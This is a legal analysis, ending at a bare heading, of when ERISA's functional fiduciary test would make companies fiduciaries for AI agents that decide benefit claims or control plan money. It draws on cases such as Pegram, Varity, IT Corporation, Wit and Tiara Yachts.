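# When an AI agent exercising discretion should count as a fiduciary

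## What the functional test asks

A fiduciary is a person whom the law requires to act loyally and carefully for someone else's benefit. The usual example is a trustee who looks after an inheritance for a child, who is called the beneficiary. Most people in business owe each other less. A shopkeeper must not lie about the goods but may hold out for the best price, while a trustee who bargained that way against the child would break the law. The law can identify a fiduciary by title and consent, based on who agreed to be trustee, or by conduct, based on who actually made the decisions.

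US law on workplace benefits determines who is a fiduciary mainly by conduct. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs private employers' pension and health plans, as well as benefits such as disability and death cover. Anyone who exercises discretion over such a plan, or controls its money, is a fiduciary to that extent, regardless of job title or contract. Lawyers call this a functional test. AI software can now make decisions of this kind and act on them, so it is useful to know whether the same test can be used to determine when the software, or a company behind it, owes anyone loyalty and care.

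Congress adopted the functional test after a scandal. In January 1965 a Cabinet-level committee on private pensions saw no need for federal fiduciary standards. Opinion changed quickly when a Senate subcommittee under John McClellan found that several million dollars had gone missing from the welfare funds of two local unions. *Untrustworthy* (Wiedenbeck, 2018) recounts this history and explains why ordinary trust law was inadequate. Under trust law, a would-be trustee can decline the appointment, or accept it only if the trust document includes a clause that softens the duties. Congress removed both options in ERISA. A person can become a fiduciary by acting like one, without agreeing to it, and a clause that waives the duties has no effect.

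### The definition

The test is in ERISA's definitions section, at section 3(21)(A), which lawyers also cite as 29 U.S.C. § 1002(21)(A). It lists three ways to become a fiduciary, and the first has two parts that work differently.

| Route | What the person does | Is discretion necessary? | Is unused power enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (i), first half | Manages the plan | Yes | No, the person must exercise it |
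| (i), second half | Manages or disposes of the plan's assets | No | No, the person must exercise it |
| (ii) | Advises on investing plan money, for a fee or other pay | The word does not appear | Yes, authority or responsibility to advise is enough |
| (iii) | Administers the plan | Yes | Yes, having the discretion is enough |

The second row has a gap because Congress wrote "discretionary authority or discretionary control" for management of the plan, but only "any authority or control" for the plan's assets. Under the wording for assets, a firm that pays money out of a plan's account could be a fiduciary even if it has very little discretion. Federal appeals courts have read it that way, including the Sixth Circuit in *Tiara Yachts, Inc. v. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan* (2025).

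A person must *exercise* control over management or assets to be a fiduciary, but need only *have* discretion in administration. Under the text, a claims manager who has the power to waive a filing deadline but has never used it is already a fiduciary with respect to that power. The difference could matter quite a lot for software, because an agent's permissions can include powers that its logs show it never used.

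The test applies to a "person", which ERISA defines as an individual, partnership, corporation, trust, association or one of a few other kinds of organization. The definition does not include software, so on the present text an AI system cannot itself be a fiduciary, however much discretion it exercises. The test can only identify a human being or an organization that exercises authority through the system. The Department of Labor's *Interpretive Bulletins Relating to the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974* confirmed in 1975 that a plan may name a corporation as its fiduciary.

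A title can still make someone a fiduciary, but a person without one can be a fiduciary too. Every plan must have a written document that provides for at least one "named fiduciary" with authority to run it, so that workers can find out who is responsible.

Courts cite *Mertens v. Hewitt Associates* (1993) for this preference for function over title. Hewitt was the actuary for Kaiser Steel's pension plan, so it estimated how much money the plan would need. As Hager-DeMyer summarizes the facts in *Mertens v. Hewitt Associates*, Kaiser began to phase out some operations in 1980, many employees retired early, and Hewitt failed to adjust its assumptions. The retirees sued. Hewitt's work mattered enormously to the plan, and the retirees said Hewitt had done it badly, but neither fact made it a fiduciary. The retirees therefore had to argue that a non-fiduciary should pay damages for knowingly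 taking part in a fiduciary's breach. Lower courts had split on that question, as *Liability of Non-Fiduciaries* (1993) describes, and the Supreme Court decided it in Hewitt's favor. Workers can find it very hard to hold a firm liable when it falls outside the definition of a fiduciary.

The Department of Labor had drawn the same line for professionals in general. Lawyers, accountants, actuaries and consultants who do their usual work for a plan are not ordinarily fiduciaries, but they become fiduciaries if the facts of a particular case fit one of the routes in the definition. An actuary who calculates a funding gap is an adviser, but being an actuary no longer rules out fiduciary status once they start deciding how the plan will invest to close the gap.

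### One act at a time

The definition makes someone a fiduciary only "to the extent" that he or she does one of the listed things, so status depends on the act. A company can be a fiduciary when it decides a disputed claim but not when it negotiates its office lease. For investments, status also depends on which assets are involved. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a firm that advises on one part of a plan's money does not become a fiduciary for other money that it neither controls nor advises on, although it may still be liable for another fiduciary's breach involving that money.

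The leading case is *Pegram v. Herdrich*, which the U.S. Supreme Court (2000) decided unanimously. Cynthia Herdrich belonged to Carle, a health maintenance organization (HMO). An HMO takes a fixed fee for each patient and provides the care its contract promises, so it earns more when it treats less. Herdrich's physician, Lori Pegram, decided that she could wait for an ultrasound at a distant facility that Carle owned, and Herdrich's appendix ruptured. A jury awarded her $35,000 for malpractice. She also brought a claim under ERISA, arguing that a fiduciary could not be loyal to patients while having the incentive that Carle's physicians had, since they owned the business and shared its profits at the end of each year.

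Justice David Souter, writing for the Court, said that a judge must ask whether Carle was acting as a fiduciary when it took the disputed action before asking whether it was disloyal. Harm to the patient does not settle that first question. Souter compared a person's roles to hats. A traditional trustee wears only the fiduciary hat when dealing with the beneficiary's affairs. Someone who runs an ERISA plan may have several hats, but can wear only one at a time and must wear the fiduciary hat when making fiduciary decisions.

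Pegram's decision concerned both eligibility and treatment. Whether a plan covers appendicitis is an eligibility decision, and how to respond to a patient's symptoms is a treatment decision. By judging that the case was not urgent, Pegram also decided that Carle would not provide urgent care. The Court held that mixed decisions of this kind by HMO physicians are not fiduciary. It reasoned that trustees have traditionally managed and paid out money, not diagnosed patients. A loyalty claim about a diagnosis would also become a malpractice claim, because the HMO would always defend itself by citing good medical reasons. And if the profit motive alone were a breach, for-profit HMOs could not exist, even though Congress had been promoting HMOs for 27 years.

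*Pegram* is useful outside medicine because Dr. Pegram clearly used her judgment, but that was not enough for fiduciary status, which required discretion over the plan. The holding is narrow, however. It concerns HMOs that act through their own physicians, and the Court distinguished pure eligibility decisions and refusals with no medical content, such as denying a claim only because the HMO was short of money. The holding therefore gives little protection to a company that reviews claims but treats nobody.

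### The employer as designer

An employer is also exempt from fiduciary duty when it creates a plan and chooses what the plan will offer. The U.S. Supreme Court held this in *Lockheed Corp. v. Spink* (1996) and relied on that holding in *Pegram*. An employer may offer no plan or a stingy one, and it may reduce benefits later where ERISA permits. Lawyers call these decisions settlor functions, after the settlor, who sets up a trust and writes its terms. The Justice Department has argued in a brief that choosing between terminating a pension plan and merging it with another is also a settlor function.

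The exemption covers little beyond writing the plan's terms. In *Varity Corp. v. Howe* (1996), the employer was also its plan's administrator, and it deliberately deceived workers about their benefits. The trial court found that it had done so as a fiduciary and ordered workers reinstated in the old plan, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the judgment. The employer would have been designing a plan if it had simply cut the benefit, but it was administering one when it misled people about the benefit.

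A footnote in *Pegram* describes a hypothetical plan that pays its administrators a bonus for denying benefits to every tenth beneficiary. The U.S. Supreme Court suggested that an employer might lawfully write such a plan, but that an administrator who collected the bonus would struggle to show that it had thought only of the beneficiaries. The same distinction between designing a plan and administering it should apply when software decides claims. An employer that amends its health plan to drop a drug is designing the plan, but a contractor that tunes its software to refuse borderline claims under unchanged terms looks much more like an administrator.

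### What follows from the status

The duties are in part 4 of the Act, which the U.S. Code (2023) numbers from section 1101 and lawyers number from section 401. Section 404 contains the two basic duties. The duty of loyalty requires a fiduciary to act "solely in the interest" of the people the plan covers, for the exclusive purpose of providing benefits and paying the plan's reasonable expenses. (ERISA calls the worker a "participant" and uses "beneficiary" for a family member or other person who may receive a benefit. In trust law, "beneficiary" has a broader sense that covers both.) The duty of care, which ERISA calls prudence, sets the standard of a prudent person "acting in a like capacity and familiar with such matters", so a well-meaning person who doesn't know the job can fail to meet it.

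Section 406 flatly prohibits certain conflicts of interest. A fiduciary may not deal with plan assets for its own account, take a payment from someone doing business with the plan in connection with those assets, or act in a plan transaction for a party whose interests are adverse to the plan's. Under section 409, a fiduciary that breaches its duties is personally liable for the plan's resulting losses and must hand over any profit it made by using plan assets. A court can also remove it. Consistent with the act-by-act test, no one is liable for a breach committed before becoming a fiduciary or after ceasing to be one. Under section 405, a fiduciary can also be liable for another fiduciary's breach if it knows of the breach and doesn't make reasonable efforts to remedy it.

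Section 410(a) voids, with narrow exceptions, any clause that claims to relieve a fiduciary of these duties. Insurance remains lawful. The Department of Labor also allows an employer to pay what a fiduciary owes, because the fiduciary remains liable. It does not allow the plan itself to pay, since the victim would then be compensating the wrongdoer. This may be the most alarming provision in the Act for a software vendor, because a contract disclaiming all responsibility for the product's decisions would have no effect on any decision for which the vendor was a fiduciary.

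In practice, fiduciary status protects workers less than this suggests. Wiedenbeck argues that the courts have greatly weakened ERISA's duties. In his best example, an employer uses the design exemption to add a clause giving the plan's administrator discretion to interpret its terms. Judges will then overturn the administrator's reading only for an abuse of discretion, even if the administrator is a company insider with a conflict of interest. Virtually all plans now have such a clause. So the discretion that makes someone a fiduciary also shields that person's decisions from close review. This is a serious objection to how strictly courts enforce the duties, but it doesn't change the test for who owes them.

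### Agents, and the firms behind them

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal through several steps and takes actions with tools, such as sending messages or making payments. The developer is the company that trains the model. The deployer is the company that configures the agent and offers it to users or runs it on their behalf. A user is anyone who gives the agent a task or works with its results. Suppose an employer hires a third-party administrator, a company that runs a plan's claims, payments or records, and the administrator has an agent read medical claims and pay the valid ones. The administrator is the deployer, the clerk who watches the queue is a user, and the employee seeking coverage for surgery is the beneficiary, who may never learn that the agent exists. In a retirement plan, the user and the beneficiary may well be the same person, and under section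 404(c), directing the investments in their own account does not make a worker a fiduciary.

ERISA dates from 1974, does not address this arrangement, and applies only to benefit plans. It is still useful for the wider question because firms hired by plans have argued for fifty years that they were not fiduciaries, and courts have had to decide by looking at what the firms did. Carle made this argument about its physicians' decisions. The insurer John Hancock made it about money it held under a contract with a pension plan, but the U.S. Supreme Court (1993) held that some of that money was plan assets, so fiduciary standards governed how Hancock managed it. A company whose agent handles claims or savings would probably argue along similar lines that it only supplies a service, that the customer set the rules, or that the contract disclaims the role. There is already a body of reasoning about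 each of these arguments, while most questions about AI agents have none.

Someone judging a real deployment can start with a single act of the agent, such as refusing a claim or moving a sum of money, and work through these questions in order:

1. Did the agent choose among permitted outcomes, or did it apply rules that other people had made?
2. If it had no real choice, did it nevertheless control plan money?
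3. Did it give investment advice for pay?
4. If there was an approval step, a point at which a person had to accept the agent's proposal before it took effect, did that person really make the decision?
5. Which person or company exercised authority through the agent, and so has to answer for the act?
6. If no benefit plan is involved, does some other body of law impose similar duties?
7. What would loyalty and care have required, and did the agent's conduct meet that standard?

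## Telling ministerial acts from discretionary ones

A ministerial act applies rules that others made and leaves the actor no choice about a benefit plan's policy, interpretation, practices or procedures. A discretionary act requires the actor to choose among permitted outcomes using its own judgment. Most of the daily work of running a benefit plan is ministerial, and people who do only that work are not fiduciaries, even when their mistakes cause workers large losses. Courts developed this distinction for clerks, managers and insurers, but most of it also applies to software.

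### The 1975 bulletin

The standard list of ministerial tasks comes from the U.S. Department of Labor's *Questions and answers relating to fiduciary responsibility* (1976). The department first issued this interpretive bulletin in October 1975, the year after Congress passed ERISA, and it remains in the Code of Federal Regulations.

Question D-2 lists eleven tasks. Most people would call several of them paperwork: keeping employment records, crediting workers with their service and pay, calculating benefits, and writing reports for the government or about participants' benefits. Others sound weightier: applying the eligibility rules, processing claims, collecting contributions, preparing material for employees, explaining to participants their rights and options, and making recommendations to whoever decides.

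The tasks on that list are ministerial only if the person who performs them has no power to decide the plan's policies, interpretations, practices or procedures, and works within a framework "made by other persons". A software vendor could find nearly everything its product does on the list and still not meet this condition. For example, "processing of claims" is the tenth item, but someone who processes claims and has to work out what the plan means does not meet the condition.

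Question D-3 illustrates this with two employees who have the same title, "benefit supervisor". One calculates each worker's benefit from a mathematical formula in the plan document and passes the result to the plan administrator, who authorizes payment. That supervisor is not a fiduciary. The other is a fiduciary, with the final authority to allow or refuse payment when the meaning of the plan's eligibility terms is disputed. Pension software does much the same work as the first supervisor, while an AI agent that a company lets settle disputed claims does the work of the second.

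Some offices, such as the bulletin's examples of plan administrator and trustee, are fiduciary by their nature because anyone who holds them has discretion. A company that holds such an office still holds it when software does the work. It is less clear whether the company's purely ministerial steps in that office also count as fiduciary acts. Thomson Reuters/EBIA's *ERISA Compliance for Health & Welfare Plans* (2011), a practitioner manual, concludes from D-3 that they do.

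The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, took the opposite view in *Bafford v. Northrop Grumman* (2021). According to the complaint, workers entered possible retirement dates into an online platform run by Hewitt, the pension plan's outside administrator, and received statements that greatly overstated their benefits. The court held that calculating benefits by a formula is not a fiduciary function. In a passage quoted by PLANADVISER, it added that this would be true even if Hewitt were a fiduciary for some of its other work. The court also rejected the fiduciary claims against the plan's own administrative committee. That ruling is hard to reconcile with the manual, but the court's approach fits ERISA's act-by-act test better.

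Workers who rely on a faulty calculator may still have a claim against whoever chose it. Under question FR-11, a fiduciary may rely on figures from people who do ministerial work only if it chose and kept them prudently. The U.S. Department of Labor treats the choice as prudent if the fiduciary used ordinary care and had no reason to doubt those people's competence, integrity or responsibility. A fiduciary that knew its software had been producing wrong estimates would have such a reason.

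### Clerks, managers and doubtful claims

Judges have applied the list quite literally. In *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, a 1998 Kentucky case, District Judge Hood checked an employer's conduct against it almost item by item. Disabled former employees had missed a one-year deadline for keeping their life insurance without paying premiums, and they blamed the employer for not warning them or notifying the insurer. The employer and its clerk, Debbie Sheffel, had kept the application forms, mailed letters and explained benefits to people the plan's committee had already found disabled. Only the committee could decide who qualified, and Hood held that the tasks done by the employer and Sheffel were all ministerial.

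More senior and inventive work can be ministerial too. The Second Circuit's *Tocker v. Kraft Foods North America, Inc. Retirement Plan* (2012), an unpublished order, concerned Robert Varone, a benefits manager whose staff calculated pensions and answered employees' questions. Edward Tocker wanted to join a workforce reduction program without losing his long-term disability payments. Senior managers told Varone to find out whether that was possible. He reviewed the plan, asked the insurer for its interpretation, and reported that they could arrange the facts to allow it. They put Tocker on disability leave, reinstated him for one day, and then terminated him under the program.

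Tocker argued that Varone had really made the decision, because the vice president of human resources had "rubber-stamped" his proposal. The Second Circuit rejected this argument, noting that Tocker had cited no ERISA case that used such a theory and that the record showed people above Varone had started the search and adopted its result. Likewise, an AI agent that devises a proposal, however ingenious, would not be exercising discretion over the plan if somebody else really decides whether to adopt it. The order gives much less guidance on cases where the person who approves the proposal doesn't review it.

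The harder cases concern people who work under someone else's rules but have to decide what those rules mean. In the Ninth Circuit's *IT Corporation v. General American Life Insurance Company* (1997), an employer had hired General American to process health claims and pay them from the plan's bank account. The plaintiffs said General American had paid more than $600,000 in medical bills for an employee's ineligible child. The contract described the company's work as "purely ministerial functions", wording that follows the bulletin almost word for word. It also required General American to refer all "contested or doubtful" claims to the employer. The trial judge relied on the contract and dismissed the suit.

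The appeals court reinstated it. Judge Andrew Kleinfeld accepted that a firm can avoid fiduciary status by doing only "cut and dried things" under a client's direction. A bookkeeping service does not become a fiduciary by sending Mercy Hospital a check for $950 when a fiduciary tells it to. But General American had to interpret the plan to decide which claims were doubtful, and the employer would rarely hear of a doubtful claim unless General American had first made that decision. The rules were also too elaborate to apply without judgment. Kleinfeld compared the work with his own as an appellate judge. Appellate judges "merely apply law to facts" within a framework that binds them, but the questions are often close.

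An earlier decision had held that an administrator was not a fiduciary even though it paid uncovered claims, paid some claims twice and paid others late. Kleinfeld explained that "the power to err", as when a clerk types the wrong code, is not discretion. So the $600,000 payment could have been a clerical slip or a misjudgment about what the plan meant, and only a misjudgment would suggest that General American had discretion. Because there had not yet been a trial, the Ninth Circuit held only that General American might be a fiduciary. The court's second reason, that the company controlled the bank account, does not depend on discretion.

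### Answering workers' questions

The bulletin counts preparing employee communications and advising participants of their options as ministerial tasks, so a chatbot that answers questions about benefits may be doing only ministerial work. But in *Varity Corp. v. Howe* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employer acted as a fiduciary when it misled employees about the security of their benefits.

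Varity owned Massey-Ferguson, a maker of farm equipment, and wanted to move its money-losing divisions, along with the benefits it owed their workers, into a new subsidiary. At a 30-minute meeting in 1986, it gave the workers a side-by-side comparison of about 20 benefits under the old and new plans and told them their benefits would be secure. About 1,500 agreed to transfer. The new company was insolvent from its first day. By the end of its second year, it was in receivership and the workers had lost their nonpension benefits.

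Varity argued that it was not administering the plan at the meeting, because neither the plan nor the statute required it to make those statements. The Court replied that administration includes the ordinary means of achieving a plan's purpose, and that the main function of fiduciary duty is to constrain discretionary powers "controlled by no other specific duty". It also mattered that the statements were about the future of benefits and came from people with authority to speak for the plan, and that reasonable employees could have thought the plan's administrator was addressing them. Three justices dissented.

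Under these decisions, a chatbot that looks up a worker's deductible in the plan document is doing ministerial work. A chatbot on the plan administrator's website that assures a worker her retiree health coverage is safe comes much closer to *Varity*. The worker knows that the administrator runs the plan, and she probably cannot tell which of the chatbot's statements the administrator has checked. The administrator's one good argument would be that the Court's holding refers to "intentional representations" and that it may never have intended an assurance its software made up. That argument would fail if the administrator had instructed the chatbot to reassure people.

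### Writing the rules that decide claims

A company can also exercise discretion long before any particular claim arrives, when it writes the rules for deciding claims. United Behavioral Health (UBH) administers mental health and addiction benefits for employers' plans. The plans in the Ninth Circuit's *David Wit v. United Behavioral Health* (2023), perhaps as many as 3,000, covered treatment only if it was consistent with generally accepted standards of care. UBH wrote internal guidelines to apply that condition and used the same ones for all the plans. Its clinicians consulted them when deciding requests. Under the 2014 version, UBH approved admission only if "acute changes" in the patient's symptoms and circumstances made treatment in a less intensive setting unsafe or ineffective. Patients sued, arguing that UBH had made the guidelines too strict to save money.

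The patients won at trial and then lost much of the judgment on appeal. The Ninth Circuit held that the plans required treatment to meet accepted standards but did not oblige United Behavioral Health (UBH) to cover all treatment that met them. It reversed the finding that UBH had wrongly denied benefits. It left in place the findings that financial incentives had affected how UBH developed the guidelines, so long as they did not depend on the trial court's misreading of the plans. *United Behavioral Health Patients' Coverage Fight Not Dead Yet* (Wille, 2025) reports that, on remand, Magistrate Judge Joseph Spero let the patients continue with their claims of disloyalty and imprudence.

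In February, Spero ruled for them in the *Amended Remedies Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He declared that UBH "acts in a fiduciary capacity when it develops, revises, and adopts its Guidelines", and that it had breached its duties of loyalty and care in doing so. The order states that the guidelines are not terms of the plans. An employer that wrote the same restrictions into its plan would have been designing the plan, whereas UBH was implementing terms that someone else had written. Spero barred UBH from using the old guidelines to apply the condition about accepted standards. For five years, any new criteria it adopts for that purpose must accurately reflect those standards.

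*Wit* is weaker authority on fiduciary status than this may suggest. Both sides had agreed that the plans gave UBH discretion to create tools such as the guidelines, so the appeals court did not have to decide the point. UBH also had discretion over individual claims. Still, the 2026 order treats writing the guidelines as a fiduciary act in itself. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss or Strike* (2025), another judge allowed a second suit against UBH, based on a similar theory, to proceed. The patients in that suit say that the company deliberately designed policies to reduce the number and value of the claims it would approve.

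In software, people exercise design-time discretion when they choose a system's rules, training data, thresholds or instructions. Run-time discretion is whatever choice remains when a particular claim arrives. UBH exercised design-time discretion when it wrote its guidelines, and run-time discretion when its clinicians judged a patient's file. Even if a vendor proves that its program had no choice at run time, somebody may have exercised discretion in writing it.

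### Three systems, one denial

Disputes about automated denials have reached the courts, including one over Cigna's PxDx algorithm that Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed* describes, but an invented case isolates the differences better. A worker has had a stroke and asks her health plan to pay for a third week of inpatient rehabilitation. The plan covers care that is "medically necessary". Consider three administrators that each use different software, all of which deny the request:

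- The first uses a lookup table that allows 14 days of inpatient rehabilitation after a stroke.
- The second uses a statistical model, trained on earlier patients' records, that estimates a 52% chance that she will benefit from staying. The administrator approves requests at 60% or above.
- The third uses an agent built on a language model. It reads her physicians' notes and the plan, concludes that she could continue her therapy at home, and refuses the claim.

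| System | Who set the standard? | How many outcomes do the instructions permit? | Who can interpret the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Whoever wrote the 14-day limit | One | Nobody while it runs |
| Score with a cutoff | Whoever chose what to predict and where to put the cutoff | One | Nobody while it runs, though the administrator can move the cutoff |
| Language-model agent | The plan's author, in two words that leave many cases open | Often several | The agent, in each claim |

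Applying the table is ministerial. In *IT Corporation*, Kleinfeld noted that the plan apparently had no schedule of illnesses and treatments with dollar limits that would separate routine claims from doubtful ones. With a complete schedule, General American's staff might have been only typing codes and mailing checks. It still matters who set the limit. If the employer wrote 14 days into the plan itself, it was designing the plan and owed no fiduciary duty in choosing that number. If the administrator chose 14 days as its own interpretation of "medically necessary", it was exercising discretion, as UBH did.

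Someone also has to turn a patient's file into an entry that the table can match. That step is clerical if the hospital's bill already carries the code. If an agent has to decide whether a complicated stay was stroke rehabilitation or something else, that step may involve interpretation, even though the table itself leaves no choice.

The statistical score also permits only one outcome for each claim, but it depends on much larger design choices. The plan does not mention a patient's chance of benefiting from treatment. People decided to treat a prediction of that chance as equivalent to medical necessity, and to set the cutoff at 60%. With a cutoff of 50%, the same patient would have had her third week. People chose the prediction, the records and the cutoff, even if no person chose the model's weights, as an administrator might point out. An administrator with the power to move the cutoff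 could also be a fiduciary for that power, even if it has never used it.

The agent has run-time discretion. On a borderline file, it might approve the week, deny it, approve four days or ask the physician for more information, and "medically necessary" would permit more than one of these. Advocate Magazine's *ERISA the current state of the standard of review* quotes a Ninth Circuit decision describing discretion as the "power to construe disputed or doubtful terms". An agent whose reading of a doubtful term takes effect without further review does the work of the second benefit supervisor. Legally, the discretion belongs to the person or company behind the agent.

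Hospitals and HMOs might point out that medical necessity is partly a medical question. If an HMO's own physicians used an agent while treating patients, the HMO might be able to rely on the exemption for mixed decisions that the U.S. Supreme Court (2000) created in *Pegram*, but an administrator that only reviews claims probably could not.

Some administrators may try to avoid the question by having the agent pay the clear claims and send the doubtful ones to a person. *IT Corporation* suggests that the agent would still have discretion, because deciding which claims are doubtful also requires interpreting the plan. No person would review the claims the agent considers clear. The administrator could make the sorting ministerial by defining "doubtful" mechanically, for instance as any claim over $5,000 or with a code that is not on a list.

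The same software can do ministerial or discretionary work, depending on its instructions. If an administrator tells a language model to find the diagnosis code on a bill and apply the 14-day limit, the model is doing clerical work, however sophisticated it is. It has discretion once the administrator replaces the limit with an instruction to approve "reasonable" stays.

### The objection that a program only computes

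A company might reply that a program cannot have discretion because it only computes, using code, training and instructions that people supplied. Every result would then fall within a framework "made by other persons", and the agent would be a much more complex version of the supervisor who applies a formula.

This reply makes discretion depend on what happens inside the actor, but under the bulletin and the cases it depends on what the actor's instructions leave open. Kleinfeld asked whether the plan and the contract had settled the question for General American's staff, not how the staff reached their conclusions. He found that, on the record so far, the documents had not settled it. *IT Corporation* was about a company with human staff, so applying it to software is an inference, but nothing in its reasoning depends on how the decision-maker works. A human reviewer's brain might also follow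 fixed physical laws, and nobody would think that made the reviewer's job ministerial.

If discretion consists of the choices that the instructions leave open, an outsider can look for it without understanding the model. Suppose two competent reviewers receive the plan, the instructions and the stroke patient's file. If one could approve the third week and the other refuse it without either disobeying an instruction, the instructions did not decide the claim. They probably did decide it if every competent and careful reviewer would reach the same result.

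The objection probably fails even in its stronger version, which is that the missing rule is in the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and the developer is the "other person" who made it. It is unlikely that anyone at the developer decided when a stroke patient needs a third week of rehabilitation, and nobody at the administrator can read such a rule in the weights. The bulletin refers to policies, interpretations, rules, practices and procedures, which people adopt and a clerk can follow. A model's tendency to decide claims in a certain way seems more like an experienced reviewer's habits of judgment, which don't make the reviewer a clerk.

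Even if the objection succeeded, it might not help the company much. If the model and the instructions together determine the outcome of every claim in advance, then whoever chooses them decides the claims. An administrator that chose them to implement a plan's terms was therefore exercising design-time discretion, as UBH was. A worker challenging her denial would then have to examine the company's reasons for choosing that model and those instructions, as well as the handling of her own claim.

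### Why random variation is not discretion

Language models can give different answers to the same question, because the software often picks each word partly at random from a set of likely ones. An agent might refuse the stroke patient's third week on Monday and approve it on Tuesday, although nothing in the file has changed. This variation does not by itself show that the agent has discretion.

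But discretion depends on which outcomes the instructions permit, and a random process can produce outcomes they forbid. Suppose a fault in the lookup table reverses one decision in every thousand. The results now vary, but the table still permits only one answer to each claim, so the reversed decisions are errors, like the clerk's mistyped code. A language-model agent can err in the same way, for example by misreading the date of the stroke. If it reads the date correctly but takes a narrow view of what counts as necessary care, it has interpreted the plan, and a mistake there is more like the misjudgment that Kleinfeld thought General American might have made.

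Making the agent more consistent does not remove its discretion either. An administrator may be able to set the software always to pick the most likely word, which makes its answers much more repeatable. The agent might then refuse this patient every time, but "medically necessary" would leave as much room for judgment as before. If an administrator with authority over borderline claims decided them by tossing a coin, the discretion would lie in the administrator's choice to toss it, not in the coin. The administrator would struggle to defend that choice as prudent.

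Variation can still be useful evidence. An auditor could run the same file through the agent twenty times and, if the results differ, give both versions to a reviewer who has the plan and the instructions. If the reviewer finds both defensible, the instructions probably left a choice. If one relies on a treatment the patient never had, the auditor has found an error. Twenty identical results would prove little, because the agent may be consistently applying its own interpretation.

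## When control of money is enough without discretion

A company whose agent has no discretion can still be a fiduciary if the agent moves plan money, because ERISA requires only "any authority or control" over plan assets. Fiduciary status is therefore in question again once the administrator of the lookup table with the 14-day limit connects it to the plan's bank account.

The leading case is *Tiara Yachts, Inc. v. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan* (2025), a Sixth Circuit decision written by Judge Bloomekatz. It concerns claims software that had followed the same rule since 1997. Tiara Yachts, a boat builder, alleges that the rule wasted its health plan's money and that Blue Cross, which ran the software, then charged a fee for recovering some of it.

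### The boat builder's complaint

Tiara Yachts, a Michigan company, paid its employees' medical costs through a self-funded plan instead of buying insurance. In January 2006 it hired Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan (BCBSM) to run the plan. Under their contract, BCBSM interpreted the plan's terms, decided claims, worked out how much to pay and paid the doctors and hospitals. Tiara Yachts paid a monthly fee and deposited money in a bank account that BCBSM owned and used to pay claims. Tiara Yachts could dispute any payment within 60 days or request an audit of the previous 24 months. It renewed the contract every year until it left in December 2018.

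The rest of the account is only alleged, because BCBSM moved to dismiss the case before either side had to produce evidence. A judge deciding such a motion assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether the law would then support the claim.

BCBSM is one of 38 regional insurers known as the Blues, each of which negotiates prices with medical providers in its own area. BCBSM had promised that if a Tiara Yachts employee received care in Tennessee, for example, it would pay what Tennessee's Blue would pay. But when a bill came from an out-of-state provider outside the local Blue's network, a feature of BCBSM's software called "flip logic" flipped the provider's status and paid whatever the provider charged.

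The complaint, which Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan (2025) reproduced paragraph by paragraph in its answer, quotes internal emails from 2017. According to one email chain, flip logic was "in direct contradiction with the group-elected benefit", and BCBSM had a "fiduciary responsibility" to the customers affected. By the emails' figures, BCBSM paid $26.7 million in 2016 on about 30,000 such claims from all affected customers, which would have cost $7.1 million at the local Blues' prices.

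In January 2018 BCBSM enrolled its self-funded customers in a Shared Savings Program. Outside firms looked for overpayments before and after the money went out, and BCBSM kept 30% of whatever they prevented or recovered.

In a hypothetical claim, a hospital bills $10,000 for care that should cost the plan $4,000. The software pays the full bill, and a contractor later recovers the extra $6,000. The administrator keeps 30% of the recovery as a fee, or $1,800, and returns $4,200 to the plan. The plan has spent $5,800 on $4,000 worth of care, and the administrator has earned $1,800 that it would not have earned by paying the right price initially. If the contractor catches the error before payment, the plan still spends $5,800, with $4,000 going to the hospital and $1,800 to the administrator. If nobody notices the error, the plan loses the whole $6,000 and the administrator earns nothing extra.

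### Why any control was enough

District Judge Robert Jonker dismissed the case. He agreed that BCBSM controlled the plan's money, but he thought Tiara Yachts had a contract dispute and was complaining about how BCBSM ran its whole business. He also held that ERISA did not provide the remedies Tiara Yachts wanted.

The Sixth Circuit reversed the district court in May 2025. For the overpayments, Judge Bloomekatz asked only whether BCBSM had controlled plan assets. Tiara Yachts alleged that it had, because BCBSM decided which claims to pay and how much to pay, and then wrote the checks. Every federal appeals court to consider the question had held that control over plan assets need not be discretionary to make someone a fiduciary, so the court did not decide whether BCBSM had also used discretion when it overpaid. It also held that Tiara Yachts could sue to recover the plan's losses.

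The case is especially useful for software because flip logic, as Tiara Yachts describes it, involved no judgment about any particular claim. If the provider was out of state and outside the network, the plan paid the full charge. One could argue that BCBSM exercised discretion in 1997, when it adopted the rule, much as United Behavioral Health did when it wrote its guidelines, but the Sixth Circuit didn't need that argument.

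The money must belong to the plan. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Brief for the U.S. Secretary of Labor as Amicus Curiae*, filed in June 2024 to support Tiara Yachts, explains that whether it does depends on ordinary property rights. When a self-funded employer sends an administrator money to pay claims, the money generally remains a plan asset even in the administrator's own account, as the Sixth Circuit held in *Hi-Lex Controls, Inc. v. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan* (2014). An insurer that sells a policy takes on the risk and usually pays claims with its own money. An administrator could therefore use the same agent for a self-funded employer and an insured one but control plan assets only for the self-funded employer.

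### "It is a contract matter"

Jonker had reasoned that if BCBSM overpaid, it broke its contract, and contract law should deal with the breach. Bloomekatz replied that a company can owe both contractual and fiduciary duties for the same act. Nearly every outside administrator works under a contract, so Jonker's reasoning would excuse nearly all of them from fiduciary duties.

She also used the alleged breach of contract as evidence of control. In *Guyan International, Inc. v. Professional Benefits Administrators, Inc.* (2012), employers said that their administrator had broken its promises by mixing their plans' money with other funds and spending it for its own purposes. The Sixth Circuit held that the administrator's ability to use the money in breach of its agreement showed that it controlled the money.

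The same reasoning could apply to an agent that misreads a bill and pays ten times the right amount. A clerical slip is not an exercise of discretion, but it can be good evidence of control, since the money would not have gone out if somebody else had really been deciding. *Guyan* concerned deliberate misuse and *Tiara Yachts* concerns overpayments that BCBSM allegedly knew about, so neither case settles whether this reasoning covers honest mistakes. But the statutory test is whether a person exercised control, and the text does not mention intent, so whether the mistake was careless is a question about breach.

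### "It is a system-wide business decision"

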